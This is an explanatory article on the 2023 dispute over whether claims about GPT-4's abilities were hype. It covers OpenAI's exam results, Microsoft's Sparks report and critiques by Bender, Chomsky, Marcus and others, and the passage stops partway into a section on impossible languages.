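# The 2023 skeptics' case that claims about GPT-4's capabilities were hype

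## What was claimed for GPT-4 in March 2023 and who disputed it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, some months after its chatbot ChatGPT had popularized such systems, and reported that GPT-4 beat most human candidates on a range of school and professional exams. About a week later, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (the Sparks report). They described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Critics in cognitive science, linguistics and computer science replied that the claims were hype. These critics disagreed about what was wrong with the claims, so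 evidence against one critic's argument may not count against another's.

### How OpenAI made GPT-4

Much of the dispute is about what a certain kind of training can produce, so the training comes first. Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the actual token would have received a slightly higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training lowers the quantity

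L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every position t in the text. L is large when the network gave a low probability to what came next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Nothing in the formula mentions truth, grammar or physics. If the network picks up anything about those subjects, it does so because that helps with prediction.

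This stage produces a base model, which continues text well but is poor at helping people. OpenAI explained that the training data held correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, strong and weak reasoning, and many ideologies, so the base model might respond to a question in ways far from what the user wanted. A second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), addresses this. Usually, people compare several answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly.

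Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improved GPT-4's behavior and factual accuracy but not its exam results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the base model and the tuned model did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions. The disputed abilities therefore came mainly from next-token prediction, which is why critics focused on it.

Reasoning models, which companies began to release in late 2024, go through a further stage of training. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, many of them in mathematics and programming, let it write out long working, and reward the attempts that end in a correct answer. Over many rounds, the model learns to try an approach, test it, and drop it for another before it answers. GPT-4 and models of similar ability from 2023 and 2024 had no such stage. Users could ask GPT-4 to show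 its steps, which often helped, but an early mistake stayed in the text, and every later word depended on that text.

### What OpenAI claimed at the launch

OpenAI's main claim was that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks", though it immediately added that the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations. Its evidence was a long list of exam results, a selection of which follows. The LSAT and the GRE are American admission tests for law school and graduate school, AP exams are taken at the end of advanced courses in American high schools, the AMC 10 is a school mathematics contest, and Codeforces is a site for programming competitions.

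| Exam | GPT-4 (percentile of test-takers) | GPT-3.5, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th) | 213 of 400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Verbal | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd to 59th) | 1 of 5 (0 to 7th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) |
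| AMC 10 | 30 of 150 (6th to 12th) | 36 of 150 (10th to 19th) |
| Codeforces rating | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam got the most attention. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes a later reanalysis that put the percentile well below that. The weaker results in the bottom half of OpenAI's table of exam scores were discussed much less. GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on GRE writing, slightly lower on one mathematics contest, and very poorly in competitive programming.

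OpenAI also announced that GPT-4 could take images as input. In its example, a user asked what was funny about a picture of a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port. GPT-4 described the picture panel by panel and explained that the joke was the mismatch between the plug and the phone. The public could not try this at first because OpenAI was preparing the feature with a single partner.

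OpenAI openly acknowledged that GPT-4 "hallucinates", the field's word for producing fluent output that presents something false or invented as fact. It also said the model made simple reasoning errors that seemed at odds with its competence in other areas, accepted obviously false statements from users, knew little of events after September 2021 and did not learn from experience. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points above GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own factual tests but still made factual errors. On launch day, Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, gave the limits as much prominence as the scores, and the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits OpenAI with setting a precedent by publishing the two together. OpenAI published almost nothing about the model's size, architecture, hardware or training data.

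Because OpenAI did not hide GPT-4's weaknesses, the charge of hype has to be about what its strengths meant. The Microsoft team made much stronger claims about that than OpenAI had.

### What the Sparks report claimed

Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research, and several colleagues had worked with GPT-4 for months before its release. In their 155-page paper, they wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system, the central claim quoted in Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*. They based this on the model's breadth, reporting that it handled new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting, at a level they called "strikingly close to human-level performance".

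The best-known example is a stacking puzzle, which Metz (2023) used to introduce the paper to newspaper readers in *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. The researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable manner. The collection is odd enough that the training text probably contained no ready-made answer, and a sensible answer has to account for eggs rolling and cracking. GPT-4's plan was to lay the book flat, set the eggs on it in three rows with space between them, and put the laptop on the eggs with the screen down and the keyboard up. An empty, closed bottle would go on the laptop, and the nail would stand on the bottle cap, point upward.

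The layout is good because nine eggs share a load that a single egg could not steady. However, one of the reasons GPT-4 gave for it is wrong. In the answer that Fox Business printed, GPT-4 said the nail's "sharp tip" would stop it rolling off the bottle, but the tip points into the air and only the flat head touches the cap. Readers could therefore cite different parts of the answer as evidence of physical understanding or of merely fluent text.

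A drawing persuaded Bubeck himself. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview recorded that March, he recalled asking GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for technical diagrams. He was sure that no such unicorn existed online. The figure was crude but had the horn, the tail and the legs. "It really understands what is a unicorn," he concluded. In a follow-up that Metz describes, the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to alter the program so that it drew a unicorn again, which it did. They also had GPT-4 write a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, a program to estimate diabetes risk, and a letter in Gandhi's voice supporting an electron for US president.

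Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* quotes the team's definition of AGI as systems with broad capabilities, "including reasoning, planning, and the ability to learn from experience", at or above human level. Bubeck told his interviewer that GPT-4 could not plan ahead, kept no memory between sessions and could not easily learn a new concept. GPT-4, which the team called "incomplete", therefore lacked two of the three abilities named in the team's definition. Bubeck replied that its other abilities already amounted to general intelligence in a "lowercase" sense, and that adding memory and learning would make it AGI in capital letters.

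Some of his other remarks went further than the evidence. He called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding", partly because it had outscored every human user of a website that offers mock job interviews for Amazon. OpenAI's own table puts GPT-4 below the fifth percentile on Codeforces and shows that it solved 3 of 45 hard problems on Leetcode, another site for programming exercises. Both results can be true, since interview questions are more standard than contest problems, but together they don't support the claim that GPT-4 was superhuman at coding.

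On other points he was as cautious as his critics. He said that exams written for people rely on hidden assumptions about the person taking them, and that GPT-4's training data might have included the standard test sets, so scores on them no longer meant much. He noted that GPT-4 still failed at simple addition and could not prove theorems that people did not know how to prove, and he said that proving such theorems would be the unambiguous test.

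Bubeck explained the examples with a hypothesis about training, which was the main point of disagreement with the skeptics. He argued that GPT-4's training data were so large and diverse that intelligence was the only structure able to unify them, so the network had to acquire it in order to predict well. He called this "kind of a crazy sentence" and guessed that researchers might need years or decades to find out whether it was correct. As a small-scale analogy, he described two networks that learn to solve systems of linear equations, one trained on equations alone and the other on equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three variables, as in its training, but failed at four or five, while the second could solve those too. On his account, diverse data forces a network to find general components that it can recombine. The analogy shows that unrelated text can help a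 network generalize, but this is far from showing that training produces intelligence, and Bubeck presented that step as a reasonable guess. He also doubted that word-by-word generation alone was enough for planning and revisiting mistakes. He said these would need "a slightly different system" when the model produces text, which is a fair description of what reasoning models later supplied.

### The skeptics and their four claims

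GPT-4's critics made at least four separate claims, and each needs different evidence. People often group these critics together as those who said GPT-4 was "just autocomplete".

One objection was that text alone cannot give understanding. Its chief defender is Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. She argues that a system exposed only to the marks and sounds of language cannot learn meaning, which depends on how they relate to something outside language. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, and two others wrote the 2021 paper that coined "stochastic parrot" for a language model. The paper defines the term as a model that stitches together linguistic forms by probability "without any reference to meaning" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2023). In the week of GPT-4's release, Bender complained that developers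 were ignoring the risks described in the paper while announcing "we're building something that really understands". High exam scores do not refute this objection, because it concerns what the training material can contain.

The linguist Noam Chomsky also denied that such programs understand, but for another reason. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) objected that machine learning describes and predicts and "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws", whereas human thought explains. They published on 8 March, six days before GPT-4 came out, so they were criticising ChatGPT and machine learning in general.

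The claim that GPT-4 has no world model is narrower and easier to test than claims about "meaning", because researchers can look for a world model inside a network. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is structured or changes, which the system uses to produce its outputs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, held that large language models lack one and are unreliable as a result. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the founders of deep learning, agreed that they lack one and wanted to solve the problem with a different kind of neural network. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus endorsed LeCun's image of GPT-4 as an "off-ramp" from the highway to AGI.

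Others focused on GPT-4's behavior and argued that what looked like reasoning was largely recall, and therefore unreliable. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, changed details in familiar test questions to see whether the models still answered correctly. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, tested models on planning problems, his specialty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied the argument to exams. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they described memorization as a spectrum. They argued that even if a model has never seen a given question, it has seen similar ones, and so it "can get away with a much shallower level of reasoning" than a human candidate. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how children learn, was more guarded. She told Metz it was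 not clear that GPT-4's text came from anything like human reasoning or common sense, and she thought it was a mistake to constantly compare AI with people.

The remaining claim is about the papers, and it could be right even if GPT-4 was as capable as Microsoft said. Marcus called the Sparks report a press release "masquerading as science", arguing that outsiders could not test its main assertion without knowing what GPT-4 had trained on. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related complaint about OpenAI's exam results, and Bender pressed for disclosure of training data. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Metz that big companies were using research papers for "PR pitches".

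Marcus pressed three of the four claims, and Narayanan and Kapoor pressed two. Few of the critics thought the model worthless. Marcus opened his essay on GPT-4's successes and failures by calling the model "legitimately amazing". Narayanan and Kapoor found it "genuinely exciting" and expected it to relieve professionals of dull, low-stakes work. Gopnik said that such systems were no doubt powerful, and even Chomsky and his colleagues conceded that the programs could help with computer programming and with finding rhymes for light verse.

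### What "hype" meant, and which model it was about

In this dispute, "hype" meant claiming more about GPT-4 than had been shown. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the Microsoft paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims". Ringer worried that such claims lead users to trust deeply flawed systems. It was hard to measure how far the claims exceeded the evidence because "AGI" was a vague term, and Marcus asked whether a calculator might also count as an early yet incomplete version of it.

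Bender and Gebru applied the word "hype" to alarm as well as praise. When an open letter that March called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, they and their co-authors condemned its "fearmongering" and "AI hype", as Marketplace reported. Bender's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, covered the letter, OpenAI's safety document and the Sparks report in one episode, *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023). Marcus, who signed the letter, thought the systems "extraordinarily powerful yet unreliable" and dangerous for both reasons. Critics who agreed that Microsoft was overselling GPT-4 could still disagree about whether to fear it.

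The name "GPT-4" covered several systems, so claims about it could concern different models. Bubeck's team tested an early version without the later safety tuning. Microsoft said this version was more powerful than the public one, which OpenAI planned to keep updating. Results for GPT-3.5 also might not hold for GPT-4. Mitchell had found that changing some details in a business-school exam question was enough to fool ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay then tried her prompt on GPT-4, briefly and informally, and reported a correct answer every time. That did not refute Mitchell's finding, which was about GPT-3.5.

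If a reasoning model solves in 2025 a problem that GPT-4 could not solve in 2023, skeptics who said only that GPT-4 could not solve it were still right, but those who said no language model ever would were wrong. Several critics made the wider kind of claim. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that understanding "cannot" arrive while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. Bender's argument covers any system that learns from text alone. Marcus, in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, written three years after ChatGPT's release, holds that the recurring faults are inherent in the technology. Later models can be evidence against all of these claims, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about how OpenAI checked its exam questions in March 2023, because that complaint depends only on what OpenAI did at the time.

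## The stochastic parrot and the argument from form and meaning

Bender's case against machine understanding is older than GPT-4. She and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, published it in 2020, when the models attracting attention were Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. Bender recalls in *What we can do with what we know about how language works* that researchers kept claiming BERT "understood" language, and that the paper came out of the "interminable" Twitter arguments that followed. She and Koller argued from principle that the problem lies in what a model learns from, so if they were right, no exam score could rebut them.

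### The argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reasoned roughly like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not give a learner enough to work out that relation.
4. Therefore a language model does not learn meaning.

Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. For meaning they used the notation

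M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across or get done. M is a collection of pairs (e, i), each of which matches an expression with an intent it can evoke. To understand is to recover i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", a listener who understands works out what the speaker wants done and to which window. The words go only part of the way. A photographer who asks a guest to "do a Napoleon" wants a hand tucked inside a coat, and the guest has to work that out from the situation and a guess about the photographer's mind.

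Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. Bender and Koller held that this too connects language to something outside itself, because people must be able to check whether a sentence is true in some model of the world.

Bender and Koller's definitions allow for more than critics often assume. "Outside language" can include non-physical things, since people can have intents about bank accounts, file systems or a purely hypothetical world. They define a language model narrowly, as a system trained *only* to predict strings of text. They said outright that their argument did not apply to a system with further training on, for example, reading-comprehension data, which contain more than form because they label how one text relates to another.

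The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise or show that GPT-4 is not the kind of system the argument covers.

### The octopus and the library

Bender and Koller supported the claim that form is not enough mainly with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

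O manages small talk well, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refer to, but it has noticed that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" after messages containing similar words, so it sends that. A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and begs for help making them into a weapon. O cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that O's earlier messages had seemed meaningful only because A, an active listener, supplied the meaning.

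The story makes two claims, and GPT-4 is relevant mainly to the second. The first, that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, is close to true by construction, because O has never seen one. The second is that O's *messages* will sooner or later give O away, and anyone can test this on a program that produces text. Bender and Koller tried it on GPT-2. When they asked for help with the bear, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Given a more elaborate prompt, it advised strapping the sticks to one's chest and running. They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times. It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

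That expectation was wrong, or at least very hard to defend after GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on AP Calculus BC. Its answer to the stacking puzzle was the sort of help A needed, a workable arrangement of the objects available. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 on human feedback, so a defender could reply that it is not a "pure" language model. But the tuning does not explain its scores on multiple-choice exam questions, because the base model did as well on them. OpenAI disclosed too little about the training data for outsiders to be sure that the base model learned from text alone.

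Bender and Koller mistakenly overlooked learners that extract general rules. They held that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to keep up. But a program that has learned how addition works, for example, does not need to store every sum.

A later version of the story has no emergency. In *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) asks the audience to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time, unlimited Thai food and nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any script other than Thai, so there are no illustrated encyclopedias to learn from. Bender asks whether a visitor who knows no Thai could learn it there. Counting common sequences of letters might show which ones have a grammatical function. The visitor might also find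 a book that is obviously a translation of one they know well, and decode the Thai from that. Bender argues that the only strategies that work bring in information from outside the library.

This is the better thought experiment because it separates what a learner knows from how well it performs. A visitor could become excellent at continuing Thai sentences without knowing which word means "rice". Its weakness is that it depends on our sense of what a person could work out in a library. No person could read all the books or compare every use of every word, and a learner that can do both might find things we would not think to look for.

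Bender and Koller also cited studies of how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. American infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from brief play with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Bender and Koller concluded that children need interaction to learn a language, especially moments when child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it, and that we should not expect machines to learn one without it. The inference from children to machines is weak. Speech sounds are form, so the infants failed to learn even form from recordings. Language models learn form extremely well from text alone, which suggests that a neural network may be able to learn from input that an infant can't.

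### How the phrase became a verdict on GPT-4

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument but is mostly about the risks of building ever larger language models, including the energy that training uses, the prejudices in text from the web, and data sets too big for anyone to document. The parrot comparison appears late in the paper, in a passage about readers. Readers automatically form a picture of a text's author and of what the author is trying to convey. They therefore find intent in text that a program has produced by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms usually combine.

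The paper described the danger of fluent text for which nobody is accountable. In one of its examples, GPT-3 responded to a question about a Russian mercenary group with a detailed military career for the group's leader. In another, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". More fluent output gives readers fewer signs that something went wrong.

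In the same pages, Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote flatly that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of understanding, and that the models' text is not grounded in "any model of the world". They had both Bender and Koller's argument and experimental evidence for the first claim. Researchers had found that BERT's impressive score on a test of argument comprehension fell to chance after they added altered questions, so that particular words no longer gave the answer away. This was good evidence about BERT, but it would take further tests to show whether later models fail in the same way.

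The paper became notorious before it was published. Google asked the employees who had co-written it to withdraw it or take their names off it, Gebru objected, and the company dismissed her. It later dismissed Margaret Mitchell, another co-author. The phrase "stochastic parrot" took longer to catch on. In an October 2024 interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalls that the authors felt they were "on thin ice" with this passage. In 2020 most people used language models as parts of other software, for example to choose between possible transcriptions of a recording, and the authors doubted that anyone would want much machine-written text.

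ChatGPT changed that in November 2022. Four days after its release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a magazine profile of Bender published two weeks before GPT-4 came out, used the octopus to explain ChatGPT to general readers. Bender told Weil that people who wanted to believe the models were intelligent were willing to "devalue" themselves to match what a model could do. So when OpenAI released GPT-4, critics could apply an existing phrase to it. The American Dialect Society made "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT". In March 2025, at the Computer History Museum's *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), Bender and Bubeck, who had moved to OpenAI, debated whether such models had "sparks" of intelligence or were "stochastic parrots".

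A warning about readers had turned into a claim about what machines can do. Bender was partly responsible for this, but she also resisted it. Her 2023 slides answer people who asked how it felt to see her predictions come true: "Those weren't predictions, they were warnings!" She also regrets the noun "parrot". She and her co-authors meant the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding, and she says that actual parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind.

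### Whether meaning has to reach outside language

The most direct attack on the argument rejects its definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that many words mean something to us even though they refer to nothing in the world. We can reason about the king of San Francisco, who does not exist, and about a perpetual motion machine, which cannot exist. Even a word for an ordinary object can have a meaning separate from the objects it refers to. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, so learning it cannot mean learning the set of possible stamps.

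On this view, people have learned how the concept connects to others. A stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill borrowed an example from physics, f = m·a. Few of us could say what force or mass ultimately is, but we can still think meaningfully about the equation, which relates force, mass and acceleration. On this account, a model that has learned that people attach stamps to letters has some of the meaning of "stamp". The octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks the part about what coconuts look like, much as people had part of the meaning of "water" before anyone knew its chemical composition.

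This objection is serious, but its best-known examples are weaker than they seem. Bender and Koller didn't require a physical referent. They defined intents as outside language, which includes an intent about an imaginary king. They also anticipated the general objection, replying that equating meaning with relations among words "ignores a core function of language", which is to convey what someone intends.

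Bender and Koller weaken their argument, however, by allowing language to be about hypothetical worlds. If the thing outside language can be arithmetic, it is much less obvious that text cannot convey it. A long enough text about arithmetic contains a great deal of arithmetic, which is not true of text about coconuts. Their case is therefore strong for "rope" and weak for "eight", though GPT-2's failure to add three and five obscured the difference.

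The difficulty for conceptual role theory is explaining how a web of concepts connects to anything outside it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) examines inferentialism, a related theory on which a sentence's meaning is what one may infer from it, and finds that it too needs some contact with the world, in that somebody must be able to point and say "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill partly agree. They treat reference as one optional ingredient of meaning, but think that perception and action like ours may give a machine the richest understanding.

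Philosophers have also suggested that a model's words could refer to things through the people whose writing it was trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2024 argument by Mandelkern and Linzen. We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community in which his name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the link between the name and the man. But a person who borrows a name normally intends to use it as others do, and Bender disputes that language models intend anything.

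Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford who debated Bender at a conference in 2022, goes further and proposes that a word's meaning is simply a description of the contexts in which it appears. His definition almost guarantees that a language model learns meaning, while Bender's almost rules it out. Manning told Weil that he found meaning difficult to define. In a 2022 survey of researchers in the field, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. One would expect such a split if people were using "understand" in different ways, and no result from GPT-4 will settle which way is right.

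### What text can tell a learner about the world

One can accept Bender and Koller's definition of meaning and still hold that form gives a learner enough evidence. Piantadosi and Hill argue that because human concepts produced the text, a learner may be able to infer those concepts from it, just as astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the movements it caused in the moon. Text shows only a small part of human thought, but that can be enough. Mathematicians have shown that one can sometimes recover the shape of a system with many dimensions from a single measurement taken repeatedly over time.

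Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of color (which shades are close to one another). In another study they cite, a few examples connecting words to the real thing were enough to align a language model's whole structure with the real one. The text had supplied most of the structure, which is much more than "no way to learn meaning" suggests. But somebody still had to supply the few examples that connected that structure to the real thing, as one would expect from Bender's library.

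Bender and Koller made a similar concession about computer code. They had imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and said it could not learn to execute a program. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that the meaning of Java "could conceivably be learned" from those tests, but only by a learner whose developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

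Their argument depends heavily on that condition, and they gave little reason for it. A model has to get a program's output right to predict the next line of a unit test well, so ordinary prediction already rewards it for working out what the program does. Ordinary prose has many similar passages, such as recipes that say how the dish should look and exam questions followed by answers. The text that companies train on is therefore less like the library's holdings than Bender and Koller's premise requires. It is still only text, but much of it records what happened when somebody did something.

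Bender and Koller were less willing to let evidence from translation count against their conclusion. Programs had learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on translated sentences, this "would seem" to contradict their conclusion, but said they would then conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. That may be reasonable, but someone who responds to every success this way is no longer making a claim about what the programs can do, only deciding whether to call it understanding.

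*Agentic Large Language Models* also summarizes a 2023 argument by Ellie Pavlick, who wanted to settle the matter by studying the networks' internal representations. Researchers have since looked for world models in these representations, and their results bear on the 2021 paper's denial of "any model of the world".

### Human feedback and images

The premise that a language model learns only from form was true of GPT-2 but is doubtful for GPT-4, which OpenAI also tuned with human feedback and trained to take images as input.

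The people who compare answers for human feedback usually prefer the one that does more of what the person asking wanted. Their choices are information about communicative intent, which Bender and Koller said was missing from text. Bender and Koller had themselves suggested that a learner could pick up some meaning from conversations marked for whether they succeeded, so by their own rule the argument does not cover the tuned GPT-4. Bender (2025) still presents it as an argument about systems whose "only input is form", and gives GPT-3 as the example. That description fits the original GPT-3 but not the chatbots that followed. She could correctly reply that a preference reaches the network only as a number attached to a string, so the network still has no access to the situation the words were about. But that is a different and weaker argument, about how *much* of the intent reaches the network.

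GPT-4's ability to take images as input is harder to reconcile with Bender's argument. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model trains on English text and photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They deliberately chose a test they called ridiculous, and wrote that a system that had learned the meaning of a human language could answer questions about things in pictures. GPT-4 passed a test of this kind when it explained the joke in OpenAI's picture of the phone and the monitor plug.

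Bender has conceded that models trained on images together with text may meet the definition "in an extremely thin way". In the 2024 interview she added that people will believe a model links text and images more than it really does, because they do so much of the sense-making themselves. Both remarks are reasonable. A captioned photograph of a dog is a poor substitute for years of living among people who talk about dogs. But the concession changes the argument, because the 2020 paper offered a proof that a certain kind of system learns no meaning. If GPT-4 learns a little, the only way to find out how much is to test it.

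### Whether the phrase predicts anything

In a May 2026 essay, Bender says that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She also says that "stochastic" already allows for new output. She had said much the same in 2024, when an interviewer objected that chatbots produce text nobody has written before. She answered that "stochastic" means randomized according to a probability distribution, so the model parrots its training data "but not verbatim".

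If the phrase "stochastic parrot" never implied copying, the common rebuttal that a model can produce an original poem or a new mathematical proof does not refute it. But the phrase is then also no basis for dismissing GPT-4, because a description that fits a model whether it succeeds or fails gives no reason to expect failure. Someone who said in 2023 that GPT-4 was a stochastic parrot and *therefore* could not reason was adding a prediction of their own.

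Even a description can be tested, because it can be inaccurate. Researchers can investigate whether a network combines words "haphazardly" and whether it draws on any model of the world, because both are questions about how the network works.

Bender has also made a remark that sounds like an empirical claim. In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that November, Bender (2024) told students not to rely on language models for information. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions.

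Taken literally, this is false. The LSAT's multiple-choice questions have five options each, so someone who guesses on 100 of them can expect about 20 right answers, and the probability of getting 50 or more is below one in a billion. GPT-4 scored around the 88th percentile. If it had seen some of the questions in training, the score would be less trustworthy, but recalling answers is still not chance. GPT-4's answers plainly depend on the question, unlike a Magic 8 ball's.

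Bender probably meant instead that nothing in the way a model produces text aims at truth. In the interview a month earlier, she had explained that a model only ever works out a likely next word, and that if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance". Next-token prediction does not aim at truth, but it does not follow that accuracy is an accident. People wrote much of the training text to say true things, so a system that predicts it well will often say true things too. Human feedback then pushes the model further that way.

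Bender's warning about relying on chatbots for information does not need the claim about chance and is better without it. In her 2023 slides, she called such a system "arguably more dangerous at 95% accurate than 70%", which makes sense only if accuracy can rise for reasons other than luck. Users who find three answers in ten wrong soon learn to check, but many will stop checking when only one in twenty is wrong, and the wrong answer will be as fluent as the rest.

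## Chomsky's charge that prediction is not explanation

Bender's argument was about what language models learn from, whereas Chomsky and colleagues objected to what the models learn to do. In their New York Times essay, they argued that intelligence requires explanation, and that explaining something means saying what could and could not be the case. They concluded that programs like ChatGPT were not intelligent, because machine learning only describes and predicts.

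Chomsky and his co-authors used a falling apple to distinguish description, prediction and explanation. Someone who lets go of an apple and says "The apple falls" is describing what happened. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation, which they called thinking, adds that any such object would fall, and that this one would not have fallen without gravity.

This account of explanation is reasonable, but the inference from how a network trains to what it can do is weak. Physics textbooks contain many sentences about what would have happened without gravity, and a network that predicts those sentences well can also write them. Chomsky and colleagues must therefore have meant that the network writes them without anything like reasoning about gravity. Whether that is true depends on the network's internal representations.

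Two of their supporting points are weaker. They complained that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round, but so can people. They also quoted the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that scientists look for "powerful and highly improbable theories", and contrasted this with programs that work only with probabilities. Popper called a good theory improbable because it rules out so much, which has little to do with the probability a network gives to the next word. The words "bends space-time" are quite likely in a chapter on relativity, even though the theory is improbable in Popper's sense.

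The essay also makes three testable claims. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that such programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal ease, that they may misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", and that their predictions "will always be superficial and dubious". The first claim matters mainly to the study of human language, because a program that could learn languages no child can learn would be a poor model of a child but no less intelligent. The other two are forecasts about machines.

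### Do language models learn impossible languages as easily?

Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. Hunter (2024) gives the standard example in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, English speakers move the third word to the front. In "The dog in the corner will bark" they move the sixth word, and in "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" they move the eighth and leave the earlier "will" alone. The rule depends on how words group into phrases, so no rule based on counting words works for all three sentences. Linguists find rules of this kind everywhere and have never found a language that relies on counting instead, so they infer that children cannot acquire one in the normal way.

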